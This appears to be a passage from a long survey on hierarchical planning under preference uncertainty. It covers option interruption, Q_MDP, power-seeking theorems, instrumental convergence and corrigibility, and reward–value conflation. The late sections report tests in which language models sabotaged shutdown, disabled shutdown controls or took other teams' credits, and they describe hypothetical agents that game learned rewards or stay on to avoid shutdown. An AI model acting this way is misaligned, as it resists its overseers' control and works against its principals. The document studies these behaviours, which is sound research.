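Sometimes the parent doesn't need to pass anything to the child. If the taxi's navigation routine always ends at the same location with everything else unchanged, the route doesn't affect Qe. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, the route does affect Qe, because a longer route leaves less fuel. Marthi and colleagues conclude that the child needs exit values only for variables that it affects and that matter to the parent. This seems a good rule for preference uncertainty too. A controller that lifts a cup from a shelf doesn't need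 the tea-or-coffee belief, but a routine that decides how to use the last of the milk probably does.

However, their algorithm calculates the exit values when the parent calls the child. If those values average over a belief, they reflect the belief at the time of the call. The child could respond to later information only if the belief were part of the state it observes, or if the parent sent new values while the child was running.

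### Interrupting an option

Another repair leaves the option unchanged but lets the agent abandon it. Let μ be the upper level's policy for choosing options. In Sutton and colleagues' method, the agent compares Qᵘ(s, o), the expected return from continuing the current option o until it ends and then following μ, with Vᵘ(s), the expected return from choosing again now according to μ. The agent makes this comparison at each step and interrupts the option whenever Qᵘ(s, o) is less than Vᵘ(s).

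They prove that this never lowers the expected return from any state, and that it raises the return from any state where there is some chance of an interruption. The proof starts with a single option. If the agent never reaches a point where switching looks better, nothing changes. If it does, it exchanges Qᵘ(s, o) for the larger Vᵘ(s). Following one modified option and then the old policy is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Repeating the argument for each later option gives the result for the whole policy.

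In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open area using options that each lead to a landmark. Going all the way to every landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and takes 474, while the best possible path takes 425. In another, two controllers move a mass along a line, and the first brings it to rest halfway. Interrupting that controller shortens the trip from over 200 steps to 121. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to tasks where the agent aims for a high reward per step over unlimited time.

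These examples involve no uncertainty about preferences, and the theorem doesn't make the agent sensitive to them. If Q and V depend only on the physical state, a message that the person wants coffee changes neither, so the agent has no reason to interrupt. Q and V must also depend on the agent's belief about what the person wants. If the drink-making robot then learns that the person wants coffee, after step 3 it values continuing with tea at 0 and switching to coffee at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Its expected value overall is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 9.4, compared with 6 for the robot that can't stop.

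Sutton and colleagues describe interruption as an improvement that takes almost no extra work, since the agent has already computed the values and only has to compare them. Dietterich is more cautious about a similar procedure in MAXQ. An upper level normally needs to learn values only for the states where a subtask can begin or end. If the agent may reconsider at any time, it needs good values for every state along the way, at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. Dietterich still found the improvement worth these extra resources in many problems. Adding a belief to the state further increases the number of cases the agent has to learn.

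### Options over beliefs

If the state includes the current belief b about θ, a designer can define the option itself over pairs (s, b). The start set, the policy π(s, b, a) and the stopping rule β(s, b) can then all change with new evidence. For example, suppose the evidence after step 3 is only suggestive and the robot will learn nothing more. If p is now the probability of tea, continuing is worth 10p and switching is worth 8.5(1 − p), so the option should stop if p is below about 46%. The threshold is below 50% because the robot has already done three steps of work on the tea.

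This is planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent can't see the full state and keeps a probability distribution over it. Laidlaw and colleagues note that once the human's way of acting is fixed, an assistance game becomes a POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state. Techniques for planning with long actions in POMDPs should therefore be relevant, although their developers have mostly tested them on problems where the hidden facts are physical.

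In *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions*, He, Brunskill and Roy (2014) use the simplest kind of long action, a fixed sequence of steps that ignores any observations made along the way. These macro-actions make planning much easier because a 12-step plan built from five single-step actions has about 244 million possible sequences, while one built from five four-step macro-actions has only 125. The planner must still account for what it might observe, and the paper's main contribution is a fast way to calculate the range of beliefs that could result from a macro-action.

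He and colleagues use macro-actions of this sort only for planning. The agent carries out the first step of the best macro-action, updates its belief with the new observation and plans again. Planning with macro-actions shortens the search, and replanning after each step means the agent doesn't have to commit to a whole macro-action, which would seem a very poor way to handle preferences. He and colleagues ran the method on a real robotic helicopter that had to keep track of several ground vehicles.

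In *MAGIC* (Lee, Cai and Hsu, 2020), the robot commits to a plan for longer. A neural network proposes a set of macro-actions, or sequences of actions, suited to the current belief and surroundings, and a planner picks one. The robot performs the whole sequence. It updates its belief after each step but uses the new belief only when it chooses the next macro-action. The learned macro-actions worked better than both single steps and hand-designed sequences in tasks such as driving through a crowded junction, so committing for this long can be worthwhile.

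In the drink example, the loss would depend on the length of the sequence. If the robot can change course only every four steps, it wastes four steps on tea when the person wants coffee, and its expected value falls from 9.4 to 9.2. With five-step sequences, it falls to 9.0. So in this example the robot does almost as well using its belief every few steps as it does using it at every step, provided that nothing irreversible happens in between.

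### Asking before acting

The robot could also ask the person at the start. If a question takes up attention worth 1 and always gets a correct answer, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. This is much better than 6 but worse than the 9.4 the robot gets by starting on tea and switching if necessary. Starting on tea is better because it is right 60% of the time, and a wrong start loses only 1.5.

Now suppose step 2 uses the last of the milk, and the person won't drink tea or coffee without it. By the time the evidence arrives at the end of step 3, the robot can no longer make a good cup of coffee. Interruption is then worth only 6, the same as no interruption, while asking first is still worth 9.

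| | All steps reversible | Step 2 irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea without interruption | 6 | 6 |
| Make tea, but switch if the evidence favours coffee | 9.4 | 6 |
| Ask first, at a price of 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Do step 1, then wait for the evidence | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last row, the robot compromises without asking a question. It does one step of tea-making and then stands idle for two, so it loses 1 if the person wants tea and 1.5 if they want coffee. To stop in time, the robot must recognise the irreversible step in advance. A rule that interrupts an option only when switching already looks better wouldn't stop the robot in time, because at the end of step 1 the evidence hasn't arrived and tea is still the best guess.

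The value of a question also depends on how the lower level works. If the upper level can't interrupt the tea-making option, an answer raises the expected value from 6 to 10, so the upper level should accept a penalty for asking of up to 4. If it can interrupt the option and every step is reversible, an answer adds only 0.6. When the penalty is between 0.6 and 4, a robot with the same belief and the same person should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second. An upper level that doesn't know whether it can interrupt the task will sometimes make the wrong choice about asking.

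Interruption is worth less the later the free evidence arrives. If the evidence arrives after k steps, interruption is worth 10 − 0.2k, so asking, which reduces the value by 1, is better when k is more than 5.

The robot may do better by waiting to ask. Suppose it has to fill the kettle before any of these steps. Both drinks need hot water, so filling the kettle is a small example of a convergent subgoal. The robot loses nothing by putting off its question until the kettle is full, and by then it may no longer need to ask. If there is a 30% chance that the person will reveal their preference in the meantime, the expected penalty for asking falls from 1 to 0.7 and the plan is worth 9.3. In this example, the robot should do the shared work first and settle the question before it touches the milk.

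### The Q_MDP shortcut

Planning for everything the agent might learn is expensive, so many systems use an approximation called Q_MDP. For each possible θ, the agent calculates Q\*(s, a; θ), the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally with full knowledge of θ. It chooses the action with the highest average,

Σ b(θ) Q\*(s, a; θ),

where b(θ) is the probability it assigns to θ. The agent accounts for its uncertainty when choosing the present action, but it evaluates everything afterwards as though all doubt will have disappeared.

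This gives questions no value as a source of information, because an answer can't improve the agent's later choices if it will know θ after the next step anyway. A question that reduces the return by c therefore scores V\*(s; θ) − c for every θ, where V\* is the best return available to an agent that knows θ. Doing nothing and losing c would score the same. The agent will never ask if it can pass the time in some other way that loses less than c.

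In the reversible version of the drink example, Q_MDP scores a first step of tea-making at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 9.8 and a question at 9, so the robot starts on the tea. The comparison is the same at the next step, since another step of tea-making lowers the expected score by 0.2 and a question lowers it by 1. The shortcut works well here because the evidence soon arrives and the robot can switch.

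In the irreversible version, Q_MDP scores using the milk for tea at 6 after step 1, so the score does reflect the danger. It scores asking a question at 8.8 and standing idle for one step at 9.3, because it assumes the doubt will disappear either way and waiting carries half the penalty. If the evidence took ten steps to arrive instead of three, the robot would keep waiting and lose more than 4 points, when asking would have lost it only 1.

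In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) use the Q_MDP shortcut in an assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and words. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two. The assistant unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. Q_MDP can find a hedge like this because the action scores well under both goals. Across the puzzles, the assistant's choices closely matched those of human judges. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant would need to plan over its future beliefs to gather information, for example by asking questions.

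*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) keeps the shortcut for choosing actions and adds a separate rule for asking questions. The robot can ask a person which of two actions they prefer, but it asks only when it estimates that the answer would improve its choice by more than a threshold. In a driving simulation, the robot got better results with fewer questions under this rule than when it asked at random or whenever it was uncertain.

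They acknowledge that the robot makes two errors. It is too optimistic about acting without an answer, because it assumes its doubts will be resolved, and it values each question as though it could never ask another. They argue that these errors may partly cancel, since a robot that is overconfident now can still ask when the choice becomes important. This argument is plausible for a driver choosing a lane. It would be less reassuring if an upper level decided whether to ask and then started an option it couldn't interrupt, because the robot couldn't ask later.

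### A planner without levels

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, doesn't hand tasks to a lower level. It has no options or subgoals and chooses one small action at a time, such as moving, placing a block or breaking one, so its belief about the goal can affect every action.

At each step, a neural network takes the game's history as input and predicts what the human will do next. It also gives a probability for each type of block at every location in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, suggests actions, and estimates how well the game is going. A tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. When the human places or removes a block, the history changes, and so do the probabilities that guide the next action.

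Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that has to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it from the same reward signal. Without extra help, PPO contributed almost nothing to the house. Their best version of PPO built about 7% of it, while AssistanceZero built 27%. Early in training, most of the blocks PPO placed were wrong, so it learned to place very few. The comparison supports keeping an explicit prediction of the goal, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

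AssistanceZero did equally well without tree search after training, when the network chose actions directly. So an agent may not need to deliberate at length before every action to benefit from what it has learned about the goal, which is encouraging for fast lower-level controllers. But the network still had the full history, which a controller that receives only a subgoal would lack.

They also trained assistants by imitation, first on simulated humans building houses and then on an expert human assistant. These assistants built about 3% of the house and saved a simulated human only four or five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. In a study with real people, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed that after a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero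 would often break the other misplaced ones itself.

The researchers didn't test a hierarchical version, so the results don't show how much an assistant would lose by passing subgoals to a lower level. Players can also break misplaced blocks, and some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the finished house. The assistant can't ask questions, but it gets evidence just by watching the human build. Starting work and correcting mistakes did best under these conditions in the drink example. A building task with scarce materials, or with blocks that nobody could remove, would be a harder test.

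## Are subgoals safer or more dangerous when the final goal is in doubt?

A robot that is only 60% sure someone wants tea rather than coffee can still be certain that it should fill the kettle, because both drinks need hot water. Subgoals like this, which are useful for a wide range of final goals, are called convergent, and doubt about the final goal often doesn't change them. An upper level can then pass down the subgoal without the uncertainty and lose nothing. This could also be dangerous, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any final goal. An agent with little idea of what its principal wants could still be confident that it should pursue them.

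### How doubt raises the value of resources

Suppose the robot has a tin of tea and a tin of coffee, and a neighbour asks for the coffee. In a minute, the robot's principal will say which drink they want. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0 (the figures are again invented). The robot expects 10 if it keeps both tins and 6 if it keeps only the tea, so the coffee is worth 4 to it. The coffee would be worth nothing to a robot that was certain its principal wanted tea. If the uncertain robot counts only its principal's wishes, it will refuse the neighbour even if the coffee is worth 9 to them.

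The effect grows with the number of possibilities. With ten equally likely drinks, a full cupboard is worth 10 and a single tin is worth 1. This is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until the agent knows more.

Option value depends on the robot expecting to learn more about what the person wants. If the person will never say, the robot makes tea anyway and has no use for the coffee. So the prospect of learning more gives an uncertain agent a reason both to ask questions and to hold on to resources.

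### Turner's theorems

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s; R) − R(s)],

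where V\*(s; R) is the best return available from s under the reward function R, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, so its POWER there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. Its POWER in the left-hand room is between these values, because it can't remain in one of the room's states and has to keep leaving and coming back.

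These figures depend on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues also prove results that hold for any distribution. They take a reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. In a simplified case, an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest in only 6.

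More generally, the futures open after one action may include a relabelled copy of those open after another. In that case, under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as the second. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

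The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they give every rearrangement equal weight. Designers don't choose reward functions this way, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

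In these theorems, an observer is unsure of the agent's goal, but the agent knows its reward function and maximizes it. Applying the theory to an agent that is unsure of θ is an inference, though the mathematics carries over directly in one case. An agent that expects to learn θ at the next step values each state by the average of V\*(s; θ) over its belief, which is the main quantity in POWER. The Q_MDP shortcut makes this assumption at every step. If actions don't differ in expected short-term reward, a robot using Q_MDP will choose the one that leads to the most POWER, as measured by its belief.

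### From useful to likely

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of a person's aims but might take more time than the money is worth. To find out what we can predict from an agent's rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. In a single decision between two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are.

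Some biases do appear in more complicated decisions. The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, and in many cases to preserve its current desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the second bias, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) It also favours options that allow more choices later. For example, suppose it is offered five different prizes, one each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If it has no reason in advance to favour any of them, there is only a one in five chance that it likes the first one best, so it will probably wait.

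But Gallow shows that a preference for more choices can conflict with survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. This result assumes that every plan is equally likely to be the best, so it works better as an objection to arguments that assume random goals than as a prediction about real agents.

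In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence claim. Tarsney also assumes random goals, but measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. An agent is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps everything it could already do and adds something new. Free information cannot reduce this range, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

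Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing more about the goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the first position is worth 1 and the second about 0.92. If one outcome is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, the first position is worth about 0.11 and the second 0.25. To decide which options to keep open, an agent that is unsure about θ would similarly need to know whether its principal would be happy with most outcomes or only a few.

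Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any goal. Even this kind of power needn't come at other people's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer.

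Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a tendency to seek power isn't enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. To support those predictions, agents would have to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation can be useful for many goals without making agents catastrophically hard to shut down.

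Thorstad also questions counting reward functions. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then solve the shutdown problem by offering agents Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the states are all much alike, the number of states is also weak evidence of whether an agent would avoid ordinary shutdown.

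This objection is less damaging when the doubt is the agent's own. An agent with sensible beliefs about θ wouldn't consider every rearrangement of rewards equally likely, and it would give little weight to the possibility that people care which sheep it counts. It would gain nothing from a larger Dreamland, but it would gain from the coffee tin because it seriously considers that the person may want coffee. Uncertainty can therefore still make resources more attractive, but only those that matter under some plausible θ. If the agent's beliefs also cover how much people mind it taking things, uncertainty can also make it more careful.

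### The cake and the restaurant

In January 2025, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subgoals are naturally safer than final goals. They begin with someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't care if the oven melted shortly after the cake was done. But while out getting cocoa powder, they would care very much about the oven, the eggs and the milk, which they still need. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits against spoiling the other steps.

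The limits are broader in a restaurant, where a chef bakes the same cake to help the restaurant succeed in the long term. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so they avoid using up ingredients or damaging tools that any likely dish might need. Colleagues also need to find the eggs, so the chef puts them back in the usual place or tells the others where they are.

An example with invented numbers shows how doubt contributes to this. The last fresh lemon would improve the cake by 1 compared with bottled juice. There is a 30% chance that a later customer will order a fish dish for which the lemon is worth 5. Using the lemon now has an expected loss of 1.5, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the chef should leave it. A chef who knew that nobody would order fish would use it, and so would a chef who cared only about the cake.

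Clean plates, counter space and money are convergent subgoals in this restaurant. A chef whose final goal is the cake might grab as much of them as possible, while a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed would leave them available and might clear a counter for a colleague. The lemon has option value, as the coffee tin did, but this second chef has no reason to hoard it, because it serves the same final goal when a colleague uses it.

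Wentworth and Lorell then extend the idea from the restaurant to the whole world. An AI that avoided interfering with convergent subgoals anywhere would mostly avoid interfering with whatever people were trying to do, even without knowing their final goals. They suggest that such an AI might not need a final goal of its own and could treat even its highest goals as subgoals, with the usual limits attached. It would also have reason to be predictable and to let others find out what it was doing. These behaviours cover much of what researchers mean by corrigibility.

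This research outline proposes working out mathematically what a subgoal and its limits are, and training AI systems in teams on a wide range of tasks to see whether the expected behaviour appears.

The restaurant argument works well for an agent that understands why it is pursuing a subgoal, but hierarchical reinforcement learning methods don't guarantee this understanding. An agent learning a MAXQ subtask with a pseudo-reward for finding cocoa has no reason to avoid breaking the eggs unless the designer penalizes it. Accurate exit values, as in Marthi and colleagues' method, would supply the missing limits. A language model could fill in many of them from general knowledge, though perhaps not those that depend on what a particular user wants.

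### A different use for uncertainty

In the assistance game, an agent has less reason to defer as it learns what the human wants. This is the problem of fully updated deference. When a participant in the discussion of the proposal asked whether it was another way of making an agent unsure of its goals, Wentworth replied that uncertainty was only part of the idea. The main part is that the agent acts as though other agents around it are working towards the same final goal, and so avoids getting in their way.

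Even when the final goal is uncertain, the agent should be able to look for limits that would apply under many different goals. Provided that most goals really do share these limits, learning more about the final goal generally won't give the agent a reason to stop respecting them. The exception is when the agent does have a final goal and learns exactly what it requires, in which case some limits may lapse. For example, a chef who knows that nobody will order fish has no reason to save the lemon.

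### Do the limits protect anyone else?

Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, agreed that a well-designed part of an agent shouldn't undermine the whole. But the chefs cooperate because they already share a final goal. A chef devoted to the restaurant might still cheat a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an AI with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone with different final goals.

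Wentworth answered that Harms was thinking about separate agents, while the proposal was about the structure of goals. Each subgoal is an optimization problem with constraints that protect other subgoals. Wentworth hopes that roughly the same constraints will turn up for many different final goals. If converting the universe into batteries would interfere with most other subgoals, the constraints would rule it out. An AI might still build a lot of batteries, but it would avoid disrupting other plans and make the batteries easy for others to use.

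Harms described how constraints that keep an agent's actions local and reversible could help. An agent can check each action against its final goal, but checking every combination of actions becomes impractical when it is doing many things at once. The constraints would let it pursue several subgoals without all this checking. This could be useful to an orchestrator with many subagents. Harms still expected fixed constraints to be either too easy to get around or so strict that they paralysed the agent, and preferred an agent that notices when an action is less reversible than usual and then consults its principal. However, an agent without final goals might have no principal to consult.

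Another participant compared the constraints to prices. A single AI running many robots could set internal prices for iron ore and robot time, then let each part of its plan "buy" what it needs. It could also charge for pollution or noise. Wentworth accepted the comparison and suggested that many final goals might lead to similar "property rights", which a corrigible system would respect. Others pointed out that prices may not settle on a single answer when the value of something depends on how many people use it, as with a social network. Harms added that some kinds of damage, such as damage to an AI's reputation among people, may be too complicated to price.

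An agent without a final goal also needs another way to value resources. In an optimization problem, the marginal value of a resource is the amount by which one more unit would improve the final result, and without a final goal there is no result to improve. The agent could average the values over many possible goals, but the averages would depend on which goals it included and how it weighted them. Choosing those goals and weights means choosing a prior, which the proposal seemed to avoid.

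A rule against obstructing other chefs' subgoals can also require exceptions because of the restaurant's own needs. If the head chef closes the restaurant for several months to add seating, none of the other chefs can cook there. The closure may benefit the restaurant, but the rule would forbid it. To justify an exception, the head chef has to refer to the final goal.

Constraints based on convergent subgoals may leave some interests unprotected. One participant noted that the constraints on a chef do little to keep a kitchen habitable for cockroaches. Another described a camping trip on which a friend played loud music at night, when no other people were nearby but squirrels and birds were presumably sleeping in the trees. If most final goals can be achieved without quiet woods, these constraints won't keep the woods quiet. Many human preferences may be unprotected for the same reason. An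 agent that protects the kettle, the water and the clean cups keeps it possible to make tea or coffee, but the constraints don't require it to make coffee for someone who dislikes tea.

Conflict is another hard case, because police and armies often achieve their aims by stopping others from achieving theirs, and each side has reason to deny the other resources. An agent that could easily defeat everyone else would have little practical need to accommodate them. Harms's original objection therefore seems right about agents with different final goals, unless further work shows that the constraints extend to them. The restaurant argument is much stronger inside a single hierarchical agent, where all levels are supposed to be working for the same principal.

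### Tests on language models

Evidence about whether language models pursue convergent subgoals is recent, and early results were hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that in 2025 tests, models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions, which may not have made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

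In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined how training affects this kind of reasoning. They gave 76 prompts to successive versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and had another language model judge whether the answers showed reasoning aimed at ends such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In this model, training towards a narrow objective didn't steadily increase such reasoning.

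The study scored the model's written answers and didn't test its behavior. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no judgment. The early rise is therefore less certain than the low final rate, where the judges agreed on 88%.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested how models act by giving ten of them seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a limited budget or saving a training run before it was shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown controls. Each model did eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The researchers checked the state of the computer after each run to determine whether the model had used the shortcut, and decided two cases by hand.

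Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The reported rates imply the following counts, each out of 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
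| Same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and a threat to the model's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut much more often when it helped with the task than when it was allowed but useless, so they were probably responding to its usefulness. Raising the stakes or threatening the model's existence made no noticeable difference. Most of the models that took the shortcut had tried the official procedure first. This looks more like persistence in finishing a task than a general drive for power or survival. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, but they caution that the tasks were short and simplified, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

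None of these experiments varied how sure a model was about its principal's final goal. The closest is the vague policy, which raised the count from 4 to 14, but it created doubt about what was allowed while leaving the objective clear. The increase suggests that some models treat an unclear limit partly as permission. The blocked route may be the more relevant condition for a subagent, which can easily receive a subgoal that it can't achieve within its limits.

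In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect.

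## Can a learner tell people's subgoals from their final goals?

An agent can also put its uncertainty in the wrong place by misreading the person. People have hierarchies of goals too, and much of what they choose is a means to something else. An agent that mistakes a subgoal for a final goal may become sure that the person wants something for its own sake when they don't.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and then it should look for a healthier ice cream.

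Watching Alice make the same choice again doesn't help the assistant learn why she makes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant considers the two explanations equally likely and that Alice would pick vegetables 90% of the time under either. After a hundred dinners, the assistant is still at 50–50. Then someone offers her a healthy ice cream. She would choose it over vegetables 90% of the time if she cares about health, but only 10% of the time if she prefers the taste of vegetables. If she takes it, the probability of the health explanation rises to 90%. The new choice is informative because it separates the means (vegetables) from the end (health). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a related idea, selecting demonstrations and other feedback from several environments to narrow down the reward function.

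### A small reward for the wrong thing

Suppose r is the reward function that expresses a person's final goals, and an agent learns an estimate of it, r̂. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when r̂ also contains some of V, the value function. V measures how much future reward a state leads to under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. They say that r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

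r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

In their main example, an agent can stay or move in each of three states. In the "common" state, the reward is 0, and trying to move has a small probability ε of taking the agent to the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. Moving from there always leads to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, for an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1.

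The table uses M = 100 and ε = 0.01, with V shifted so that the common state is at 0.

| State | r | V | r̂ when β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal because it is one step away from it. An agent that maximizes r̂ can earn 3.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. If it keeps moving, it spends 98% of its time in the common state and earns about 1.0 per step. So it stays, and the person gets −1 per step instead of a possible 0.97. With these numbers, any β above about 2% has this effect.

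Theorem 1 generalizes this. However small the degree of conflation, the agent gets the worst possible average reward, −1, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² suffice.

Keeping some doubt about the reward function doesn't necessarily protect the agent. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to r and 5% to V, and can't learn more. It then acts on the weighted average of the two, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which is the mixture in the table. Given its belief, the agent is correct to stay, but the person still gets −1.

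### How preference learning produces the mixture

In a common method of reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of someone who compares clips of chess games and often chooses those in which the opponent loses a queen. This person only wants to win, but a learner that ignores their expectations will attach a reward to capturing queens.

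Theorem 2 in the later paper covers pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips, so the person's choice depends only on the value of the state where each clip ends. The standard learner treats this value as reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

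Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. If people judge states by V, the learned reward leads to an average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 0.01, this threshold is only about 1.01, so the final goal doesn't need an unusually large reward. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of V alone.

### Where this is likely to matter

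Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. The first is having high-reward states that the agent can't visit often. The second is having high-value states that the agent can visit often, but whose reward is well below average. Many tasks have the first property because they end when the agent succeeds.

The best evidence outside the three-state example comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high when it moved up the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods without compulsive behaviour. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist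 could get more reward by repeating short exercises and never moving on to the longer ones needed for a cure. Similarly, if a person wants an agent to shut down, the agent might learn to value steps toward shutdown and stay on to keep taking them.

The therapist and shutdown cases are hypothetical, and Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The theorems therefore show how bad the results of a small error can be, but not how common such results are.

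Rewarding progress can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that "potential shaping" never changes which policies are optimal. The designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains reward when it reaches a promising state but loses that reward when it leaves, so it can't gain by going in circles or waiting there.

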